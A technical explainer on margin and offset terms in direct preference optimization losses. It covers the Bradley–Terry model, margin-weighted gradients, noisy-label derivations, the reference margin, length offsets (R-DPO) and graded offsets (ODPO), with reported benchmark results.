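# Margin and offset terms in direct preference optimization objectives

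## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and how results are measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Before this stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The older way to learn from comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that this pipeline holds in memory at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss function.

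In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that practitioners took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked for DPO. Many variants followed, and several change how far the better response must be ahead of the worse one, which DPO does not specify. Offset DPO (ODPO) sets a distance for each pair from graded scores, SimPO requires the same distance for every pair, and IPO pulls the distance towards a fixed target.

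### From a pair to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, a winner w and a loser l. The responses can be samples from the model before preference training or come from human annotators (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). Practitioners often prefer to reuse a public dataset, in which another model may have written both responses.

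The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects such labels to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of w beating l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(w beats l) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

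RLHF looks for the model π that earns the highest average reward after paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and because an unpenalised model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring responses. The problem has an exact solution:

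π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too costly to compute, which makes the formula hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

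The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for winner and loser, and it drops out when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the reward gap, Δ:

Δ = β log[π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)]

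DPO loss = −log σ(Δ), averaged over all pairs

Suppose training raises the winner's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the loser's from −35 to −38. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47, down from the starting value of 0.69 for every pair. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with most weight on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

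A large value of the constant β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, while Lambert warns that a small value leaves it free to over-optimise. β also scales the gap Δ. To open a gap of 1 at β = 0.5, training has to multiply the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A margin (m), meaning a required gap that a loss subtracts from Δ, is on the same scale, so how demanding a margin of 1 is depends on β.

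### What a binary label leaves out

When annotators can only mark a winner, a preference pair doesn't record how much better the winner is. Suppose one losing summary of a forum post differs from the winner only in a slightly less apt word, while another abuses the person who wrote the post. The annotator marks both pairs the same way, and DPO assigns them the same loss whenever their reward gaps are equal. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) starts from this problem and uses harmful or toxic text as its example of a strong preference.

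The Bradley–Terry model arguably already accounts for strength of preference, since a large difference in reward means a near-certain win. With many verdicts on each pair, we could estimate that difference from the split of votes, but a single verdict has no split. Even with many verdicts, agreement doesn't measure how strongly annotators prefer a response. A hundred annotators might all prefer the summary without the spelling mistake, but only slightly.

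Graded labels directly record how much better the chosen response is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons this way. The grades are informative. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's own test set, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs, barely above chance. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clear pairs. As the chat models improved, annotators gave the lowest grade to a growing share of pairs, because two good responses are hard to tell apart.

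On a 7-point Likert scale, raters usually score each response separately, and the grade of a pair comes from comparing the two scores. Amini and colleagues use Reddit summaries that human raters had scored this way, where a pair scored 7 and 2 has a much larger gap than a pair scored 5 and 4. (Meta used one 7-point scale to rate single answers and another to compare two models' answers.) Amini and colleagues concede that many preference datasets have neither kind of grade. In that case, the scores have to come from another source, such as a toxicity classifier.

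### Where margins came from

The idea of requiring a larger margin over worse errors predates DPO. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, trained models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. During training, they added a term to the score of every wrong labelling that grew with the number of wrong labels, so the correct labelling had to beat worse ones by a larger margin. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 85.46 to 85.84 on the test set. They credited speech-recognition researchers with an earlier form of the method. Amini and colleagues point out that, with only two candidates, the objective reduces to the logistic form of the DPO loss with the added term subtracted from the gap, provided that the term is never negative.

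The margin lost its grading in sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied that method to human preferences in the same month that DPO appeared. Their ranking loss is a hinge:

max(0, δ − log π(w | x) + log π(l | x))

Once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ, this loss and its gradient are zero. With δ set to 1.0 for every pair, the winner must be about 2.7 times as probable as the loser for the loss to reach zero, no matter how much the two differ in quality. The hinge contains no reference model. A second term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for giving high probability to a selected target response.

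*Llama 2* reintroduced grading two months later in its reward model's loss, −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m), where the margin m depends on the annotator's grade. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins. The figures below show accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs, in per cent, with the margins for the four grades in brackets.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
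|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins raised average accuracy by only half a point, and tripling them brought no further gain. Most of the improvement was on the clear pairs, and the large margins reduced accuracy somewhat on the closest ones. The large margins also split the reward scores into two clusters, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for the reinforcement learning that follows. These results come from an explicit reward model, a separate network with its own output, so they are only suggestive for DPO, whose rewards are implicit.

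### How results are measured

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. The judge is usually another language model, since human raters are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare generated summaries with human-written ones, and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. The wording of the judge's prompt changed the results considerably, so win rates from papers with different judge prompts are not really comparable. DPO's win rate against PPO was 47% when GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, 54% when it was also asked to consider conciseness, and 58% when humans judged.

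AlpacaEval 2 standardises the procedure with 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The score is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model, so 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. This score favours longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate went from 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise to 64.3% when it was prompted to be as detailed as possible. Preference training tends to lengthen responses (the SLiC-HF summaries grew from about 24 words to roughly 38 to 41), so a method can gain on such a benchmark by making its model's responses longer.

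The length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for the effect of response length on the judge. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length between the two responses. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. After correction, the same change of prompt moved the baseline's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though over 38 models and with a p-value of 0.07. The method does not correct for other features that can influence a judge, such as the use of lists.

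*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper that combines several DPO variants, uses "AlpacaEval 2" and "length-controlled AlpacaEval" interchangeably, but the raw and length-controlled win rates can differ widely. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, has a raw win rate of 15.8% and a length-controlled win rate of 30.2%. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, also uses a model as the judge and compares answers against a fixed baseline.

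Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the winner gets the higher implicit reward, with 50% as chance. It measures how a model ranks existing text, whereas win rates measure the quality of what it writes. Among explicit reward models, those of Zhao and colleagues reached 71% to 73% on summaries, and Meta's averages in the table are near 63%, so a figure well short of 100% may reflect close pairs in the data as much as the model. Accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap. A winner ahead by 0.01 counts as much as one ahead by 5, so a margin can change a model considerably without changing its accuracy.

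The last measure is the KL divergence from the starting model, which β penalises. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Reaching the same reward with less divergence is better, so Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL for 22 training runs, measuring each run every 100 steps, and compared methods by the highest reward at each level of KL. They could do this because their task was to write positive film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ordinary dialogue has no such reward, so most comparisons there use a judge.

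## What a margin does inside the logistic loss

Subtracting a margin m from the reward gap Δ before computing the DPO loss gives

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

With m = 0 this is ordinary DPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) write both ODPO and SimPO in this form. The two methods define the implicit rewards and the margin differently, but the margin acts on the gap in the same way in both.

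Training follows the slope of the loss, which with respect to Δ is −σ(m − Δ). With DPO's implicit rewards, each pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(m − Δ) · [∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)]

The bracketed part of the gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and it doesn't depend on m. The margin changes only the gradient weight σ(m − Δ), a number between 0 and 1. A larger margin increases this weight, so pairs that would have little effect under plain DPO keep contributing to training. For example, a pair that the model already ranks correctly with Δ = 1 has a weight of 0.27 without a margin, 0.50 with m = 1 and 0.88 with m = 3.

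At the very start of DPO training, a fixed margin has little effect. The trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, so Δ is 0 for every pair and every pair gets the same weight, σ(m), which is 0.73 for m = 1, against 0.50 without a margin. Multiplying all the gradients by the same number is equivalent to raising the learning rate, and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this because it rescales gradients by their recent size. A graded margin, by contrast, gives pairs unequal weights from the first step.

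Later, as the gaps spread out, a large fixed margin makes the weights more equal. Plain DPO gives a pair at Δ = −1 a weight of 0.73 and a pair at Δ = 1 a weight of 0.27, so the wrongly ranked pair counts nearly three times as much. With m = 3, the weights are 0.98 and 0.88. The loss is then close to the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate.

### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

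The logistic loss keeps pushing the gap Δ wider even after it reaches the margin m. At Δ = m, the weight is still 0.50, half its maximum, and it decreases gradually from there without ever reaching zero. By contrast, the hinge loss from SLiC stops pushing at the margin, and the squared loss that IPO uses narrows the gap if it overshoots. The table gives the push towards a wider gap under each loss, with m = 1 and the hinge's slope at its corner taken as zero.

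| Loss | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, −log σ(Δ − 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, (Δ − 1)² | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The logistic loss with a margin, log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), is a smoothed version of the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ). It exceeds the hinge by at most log 2, about 0.69, and the difference is largest at the margin, where Δ = m.

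Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat all three as members of one family, the convex functions of the gap that slope downwards at zero. All three have long been used in classification, the hinge in support vector machines and the logistic loss in logistic regression. The difference in their tails matters most when a model can rank every training pair correctly. Training with the hinge then settles on a boundary between winners and losers, while training with the logistic loss reaches a similar boundary but keeps widening the gaps, in principle to infinity.

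In the hinge and squared losses, β and m act as a single setting. If ρ is the log-ratio difference before scaling, so that Δ = βρ, then max(0, m − βρ) equals β · max(0, m/β − ρ), and only m/β determines where the gradient reaches zero. The squared loss factors the same way. In the logistic loss, β also determines how gradually the gradient shrinks around the margin, so changing m isn't equivalent to changing β.

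Near the start of training, however, the effects of the margin and β overlap. Tang and colleagues approximate any loss f in the family by a squared loss around Δ = 0, and find that the loss holds the model near the reference with strength β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|. For plain DPO the ratio is 0.5. Applying their formula to the loss with a margin m gives a ratio of σ(−m), which is 0.27 for m = 1 and 0.05 for m = 3. So a margin of 1 loosens the hold about as much as nearly halving β, and a margin of 3 about as much as cutting β to a tenth. The approximation breaks down once gaps are large, but it means that a paper that adds a margin and leaves β unchanged has also weakened the hold to the reference.

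In Tang and colleagues' experiments, β mattered more than the shape of the loss. They trained summarisation models with six losses and a range of β values, and scored the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model that served as the ground truth. All six losses peaked at a similar quality and a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The best β was around 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and mostly nearer 10 for the others. In a second evaluation, with the language model PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well once β was well chosen. Comparing them at a single β could easily have made one loss look better than the rest.

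### The best gap when labels are noisy

Annotators disagree and make mistakes, so suppose that response A is labelled the winner over response B with probability p, and that the same margin m applies whichever response is labelled the winner. The gap that minimises the average loss is derived below. This derivation is original working, not a result from a paper.

Let Δ be A's implicit reward minus B's. A label for A gives a loss of −log σ(Δ − m). A label for B reverses the sign of the gap and gives −log σ(−Δ − m). The expected loss is therefore

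p · log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(m + Δ))

It is lowest where the pushes from the two kinds of label balance:

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ)

With a = exp(m), this becomes a quadratic equation in exp(Δ),

(1 − p) · exp(Δ)² − a(2p − 1) · exp(Δ) − p = 0

whose positive solution is

exp(Δ) = [a(2p − 1) + √(a²(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p))] / (2(1 − p))

| Probability that the label names A | Best Δ, m = 0 | Best Δ, m = 1 | Best Δ, m = 3 |
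|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Without a margin, the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is exactly the reward difference for that split of votes under the Bradley–Terry model. With m = 1, a 75% preference produces a gap of 1.78, which corresponds to an 86% preference under Bradley–Terry. A fixed margin thus exaggerates every preference that isn't a tie. The best gap can still be smaller than the margin. At p = 0.6 and m = 1, it is only 0.73, because the loss on the dissenting labels grows as the gap widens.

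The exaggeration arises because σ(Δ − m) is no longer the probability that a response wins. For two equally good responses and m = 1, it gives each a 27% chance, so the two chances sum to only 54%. *RainbowPO* calls the margin a home advantage, a term from an extension of Bradley–Terry to sport. However, a home advantage in sport belongs to the same team whoever wins, whereas the margin always favors the losing response.

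The bottom row of the table is closest to practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) points out that most preference datasets contain only a single rater's verdict on each pair, or only the majority's. The loss treats a pair with one label as a certain preference, even if the next annotator would have disagreed. With or without a margin, the loss for that pair does not limit its gap, so any limit has to come from other pairs that push the gap in the opposite direction, or from stopping early.

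Label smoothing is a standard protection against wrong labels. It mixes into each pair's loss a small share ε of the loss for the reversed label, which keeps the best gap finite even when every label agrees. Sun and colleagues argue that margins set pair by pair amount to adaptive label smoothing, and they derive the ε that matches a given change in margin. The equivalence is looser than their theorem suggests, because they match the values of the two losses while the gradients move in opposite directions. For a pair at Δ = 1 with no margin, their formula equates raising the margin by 0.1 with an ε of about 0.027. The higher margin raises the gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.29, while that amount of smoothing lowers it to 0.24. Reducing the margin on a doubtful pair does lower its weight, as smoothing would, but the formula then gives a negative ε.

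### The margin already inside DPO

DPO has a margin of its own, which appears when we regroup the terms of the reward gap:

Δ = β log[π(w | x) / π(l | x)] − β log[π_ref(w | x) / π_ref(l | x)]

The first term compares the two responses under the trained model. The second term, the reference margin, makes the same comparison under the reference model and stays constant throughout training. If the reference model gives the winner a higher probability, the reference margin is positive, and the first term must exceed it for Δ to be above zero. If the reference model gives the loser a higher probability, the reference margin is negative, and Δ can be above zero even while the trained model also gives the loser a higher probability.

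The pair from the earlier worked example is of this kind. The reference model gave the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −35, so with β = 0.1 the reference margin is −0.5. Training moved both to −38, which reduced the loss from 0.69 to 0.47 but only made the model equally likely to write either response. Had training stopped at −39 for the winner and −37 for the loser, Δ would have been 0.3. The pair would then have counted as correct in reward accuracy, though the model would still have been about seven times as likely to write the loser as the winner.

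Chen and colleagues turned this into a general condition. If the reference model's log-probability for the loser exceeds the winner's by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it is at or below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.47 for c = 5, as in the example, and 0.049 for c = 30. In the latter case, the pair's gradient weight has dropped to 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, by the time the ranking is about to flip. A difference of 30 is not unusual, since log-probabilities add up over every token of a response, and Chen and colleagues observed that the hard pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones.

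They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using three random seeds for each model. For Pythia, they followed 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected its ranking on fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially got wrong. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

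The KL penalty explains at most a small part of the shortfall in ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the winner the higher probability outright. The penalty keeps the model near the reference, so some wrong rankings arguably ought to survive, because a weak preference shouldn't overturn a strong prior. With β = 0.1 and 75% of annotators in favour of the winner, perfect training would shift the log-probability difference by 11, enough to flip a pair with c = 5 but not one with c = 30. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by computing the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public DPO-trained model, this was 90% or more at every β they considered, but the model's actual accuracy was 42%. Dividing log-probabilities by response length, which removes the handicap of longer winners, raised the actual accuracy only to 54%.

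It is harder to say how much the shortfall matters. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can write good answers without ranking someone else's answers well. Their training runs also used a single dataset. Still, the result suggests the reference margin is a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen one, because it is largest where the reference model was already right and smallest where the model has most to learn.

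### Adding a constant to DPO

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tested whether DPO improves when a constant margin γ is added to its loss on top of the reference margin. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Mistral-Base started from a model they had fine-tuned on open data, and Mistral-Instruct from a publicly released instruction-tuned model. All figures are win rates in per cent.

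| Benchmark | Mistral-Base, DPO | Mistral-Base, DPO + γ | Mistral-Instruct, DPO | Mistral-Instruct, DPO + γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 15.2 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 12.5 | 12.1 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 10.3 | 16.3 | 14.7 |

The constant made a negligible difference on Mistral-Base. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.8 points but the raw win rate by only 0.3 points. Longer responses could explain this pattern, but Meng and colleagues don't report response length.

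Their explanation is that DPO "already includes an implicit instance-wise target reward margin via the reference model". The algebra is right, as the regrouped formula shows, but a second margin is not necessarily redundant, because the two add. A constant γ would still raise the required lead on every pair. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reference models rank a large share of pairs wrongly, so the built-in margin is often negative.

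The argument is stronger when it is based on the start of training. In DPO, the reference margin cancels the model's initial preference, so every pair starts at Δ = 0 and a constant at first only scales every gradient by the same factor. SimPO has no reference model, so its pairs start at different gaps and the same constant affects them unequally from the first step. This difference would explain the lack of change on Mistral-Base, but hardly the drop in performance on Mistral-Instruct.

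The drop in performance may come from the size of γ. Meng and colleagues searched values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, where a margin of 1 corresponds to a shift of 10 to 100 in the log-probability difference. SimPO scales its rewards differently, using a β of 2 or more and averaging log-probabilities over tokens, so a γ that suits SimPO could be far too large for DPO. The appendix doesn't give the γ they used or indicate that they retuned β alongside it.

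The margin's size can't be the whole explanation, because *RainbowPO* varied it. *RainbowPO* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β fixed at the best value for plain DPO and tried several values of γ. Performance fell steadily as γ grew. In the main comparison, adding the margin lowered the length-controlled win rate from 41.88% to 41.70% and the raw win rate from 42.29% to 39.85%. When the log-ratios were also divided by response length, as SimPO does with its log-probabilities, the margin lowered the length-controlled rate from 44.27% to 42.77%. Two figures rose, both with Llama 3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-4. The length-controlled rate of plain DPO rose by 1.2 points, and the raw rate of length-normalised DPO by 0.8. Neither paper reports tuning β and γ together, which would be needed because their effects overlap, but as it stands the case for adding a fixed margin to DPO is weak.

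*RainbowPO* also offers a different explanation of why a constant might help SimPO. If a reference model preferred the winner by the same per-token amount in every pair, length-normalised DPO with that model would be identical to SimPO. On this view, γ replaces the reference margin rather than adding to it. *RainbowPO* therefore blends the two, using a fraction of the real reference margin and filling the remainder with a constant. The blend raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.27% to 47.45% with length normalisation, but lowered it from 41.88% to 40.18% without. So a constant seems to be useful when it replaces part of the reference margin and the rewards are averaged over tokens, but these results don't show that margins help in general.

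### Cho's doubts about the built-in margin

Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University and one of Chen's co-authors, questioned the reference margin more directly in a blog post. The first objection in Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, concerns scale. Two reference models can rank all responses identically while one is far more confident than the other. If one model's probabilities are proportional to the square of the other's, every reference margin doubles. What we care about is which response is better, so the choice between these two models shouldn't change the result much, yet in DPO it does, because β multiplies both terms of the gap. Cho would give the reference term its own coefficient:

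loss = −log σ(β log[π(w | x) / π(l | x)] − λ · m_ref)

Here m_ref is the reference margin, λ = 1 is DPO and λ = 0 removes the reference model. (Cho's notation differs, but the loss is the same.)

Cho's second objection is about which pairs drive learning. He replaces the logistic loss with a hinge to simplify the analysis, and considers a large λ. Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly then have very negative margins, which the trained model satisfies without changing. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. Their margins are large and positive, so the model keeps widening the gap between the two responses, even though it has the least to learn from these pairs. Cho calls this a weird way to keep a model close to its starting point, and suspects that DPO owes its success to luck, tuning and early stopping.

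The argument is weaker for DPO as people actually use it. With λ = 1, the starting gap Δ is zero for every pair. The logistic loss at Δ = 0 is 0.69 and the gradient weight is 0.50, so all pairs start with equal weight. A hinge at zero would indeed give no learning, but Cho is wrong that the original loss would also be very close to zero. The imbalance he describes begins only above λ = 1. With λ = 2, a pair with a reference margin of −0.5 gets a starting weight of 0.38, while a pair at +0.5 gets 0.62. Setting λ to 0 reverses the two weights, so training initially gives more weight to the pairs the model gets wrong.

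But a milder form of his conclusion still holds, because Chen and colleagues found that DPO mostly improved pairs that were already ranked correctly. Their theorem attributes this to the gradients on wrongly ranked pairs, which fade before the pairs have moved far enough. The same paper tested nine values of the separate coefficient λ, from 0 to 2, on Pythia 2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate tended to rise together when the reference term was strong and to diverge when it was weak. Removing the reference margin therefore makes rankings easier to correct, but it also removes something that maintains the quality of the model's writing. Cho noted at the end of his post that SimPO replaces the reference margin with a constant.

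### Response length as an offset

A margin can also correct for something that annotators reward by mistake. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO-trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in their training data, although the preferred answers there were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 on average in the dialogue data). Their remedy, R-DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of α for each token of the response. Carrying the penalty through the DPO derivation gives

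loss = −log σ(Δ + α|w| − α|l|)

where |w| and |l| are the lengths in tokens. In the notation used so far, m = α(|l| − |w|). With α = 0.01, a winner 100 tokens shorter than the loser gets a margin of 1 and a starting weight of 0.73. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the margin is −1 and the weight 0.27. Training learns more from the pairs in which the better answer was also the shorter one, since length can't explain those verdicts.

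The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong. Winata and colleagues print the formula in their survey with the length terms subtracted, which would require a larger margin when the winner is longer and so encourage the long responses that the term should suppress. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the original sign but calls |w| − |l| a "length margin", although a positive value lowers the required gap.

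R-DPO's offset also handles noisy labels better than a fixed margin does. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses flips the sign of both the offset and the gap, so the two win probabilities still sum to one. The optimal gap is log(p / (1 − p)) plus the offset, which means length shifts the gap by a known amount without distorting the strength of the preference. The reference margin has the same symmetry, but a constant γ does not.

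Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, and had GPT-4 compare 256 sampled answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. At a given β, the offset made answers considerably shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Ordinary DPO can also produce short answers with a β as high as 0.5, but this limits everything else the model might learn. R-DPO with a low β produced answers of the same length and had a win rate nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Its KL divergence from the reference model was also higher, which shows that the offset limited length without restricting the model in general.

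Meng and colleagues later included R-DPO in their own comparison, tuning each method separately. Its length-controlled win rate was 17.4% against DPO's 15.1% on Mistral-Base, 27.3% against 26.8% on Mistral-Instruct, 17.6% against 18.2% on Llama-3-Base and 41.1% against 40.3% on Llama-3-Instruct. Only the Mistral-Base difference is large. Meng and colleagues describe the data for that model as strongly biased towards long answers, but that bias alone does not explain why a length offset helped, because Llama-3-Base trained on the same preference dataset and gained nothing.

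## Offsets set by graded scores: ODPO

ODPO computes its offset from scores of the two responses' quality, whereas R-DPO uses their lengths. A winner that is much better than the loser therefore has to lead by a larger margin. The loss has the form −log σ(Δ − m) from the previous section, with a separate m for each pair.

### Rewards with noise

Amini and colleagues derive the loss by adding random noise to each implicit reward, as if judgments of a response varied between readings. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many measurements. R_w and R_l denote the noisy rewards, and r_w and r_l denote the implicit rewards without noise.

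Gumbel noise is convenient because it reproduces the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If R_w takes the value t, the chance that R_l falls below it is exp(−exp(r_l − t)). Averaging over all values of t gives

P(R_w > R_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(Δ)

DPO maximises this probability. ODPO instead maximises the probability that the noisy gap exceeds the offset m. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal spread follows a logistic distribution, here centred on Δ, so

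P(R_w − R_l > m) = σ(Δ − m)

ODPO loss = −log σ(Δ − m), averaged over all pairs

With Δ = 1, for example, the winner's noisy reward is higher 73% of the time, but it leads by more than 1 only 50% of the time. (Amini and colleagues give the variance of the logistic distribution as 1. It is the scale that equals 1, and the variance is about 3.3, but the formula is right.)

The noise model explains the shape of the loss, but not why the gap should exceed m rather than match it. If a score measures how much better the winner is, we could just as well maximise the probability density of the noisy gap at exactly m. That loss would be −log σ(Δ − m) − log σ(m − Δ), which is lowest at Δ = m and also penalises gaps larger than m, much as IPO's squared loss does. ODPO treats the score as a minimum. This seems reasonable when the loser is toxic, since it is fine for the model to avoid toxic text more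 strongly than the score requires, but the derivation doesn't require this choice.

### Choosing the offset

The offset for a pair is

m = α · f(score(w) − score(l))

The scores can come from a classifier or from human ratings, or annotators can grade the difference directly, as Meta's annotators did for *Llama 2*. The function f must increase with the score difference, and its shape determines how the offset for a large difference compares with the offset for a small one. The constant α scales the offset, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

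β doesn't multiply the offset, so the difference in log-ratios has to reach m/β, as *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. Amini and colleagues kept α at 1 in their main experiments while varying β, so the same offset was more demanding in the runs with a small β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also keeps separate coefficients for the margin and the log-ratios.

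### What the logarithm does

For f, Amini and colleagues chose the natural logarithm. If d is the score difference and α = 1, the offset is log d, which is negative whenever d is below 1. A negative offset lets the loser lead by some amount before the loss rises above the value that DPO gives to a tie. Substituting log d into the loss makes the effect easier to see:

−log σ(Δ − log d) = log(1 + d · e^(−Δ))

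DPO's loss is the same expression with d = 1 for every pair. At the start of training, when Δ = 0, a pair's gradient weight is d / (1 + d). When Δ is large, the weight is roughly d · e^(−Δ), so pairs with the same Δ have weights roughly proportional to their score differences.

| Score difference d | Offset log d | Starting weight | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
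| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 1.95 |

In the sentiment experiment, a classifier labels each film review positive or negative and gives its label a probability of at least 0.5. A negative review has a reward of 1 minus that probability, so between 0 and 0.5. A positive review has a reward of 1 plus the probability, so between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same label therefore differ by at most 0.5 and get an offset of −0.69 or lower. Reviews with opposite labels differ by between 1 and 2 and get an offset between 0 and 0.69.

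The logarithm here mostly reduces the gap required on near-ties, although Amini and colleagues present ODPO as a way to require a larger gap on strong preferences. The largest offset raises a pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.67, while a pair of nearly identical reviews has almost no weight.

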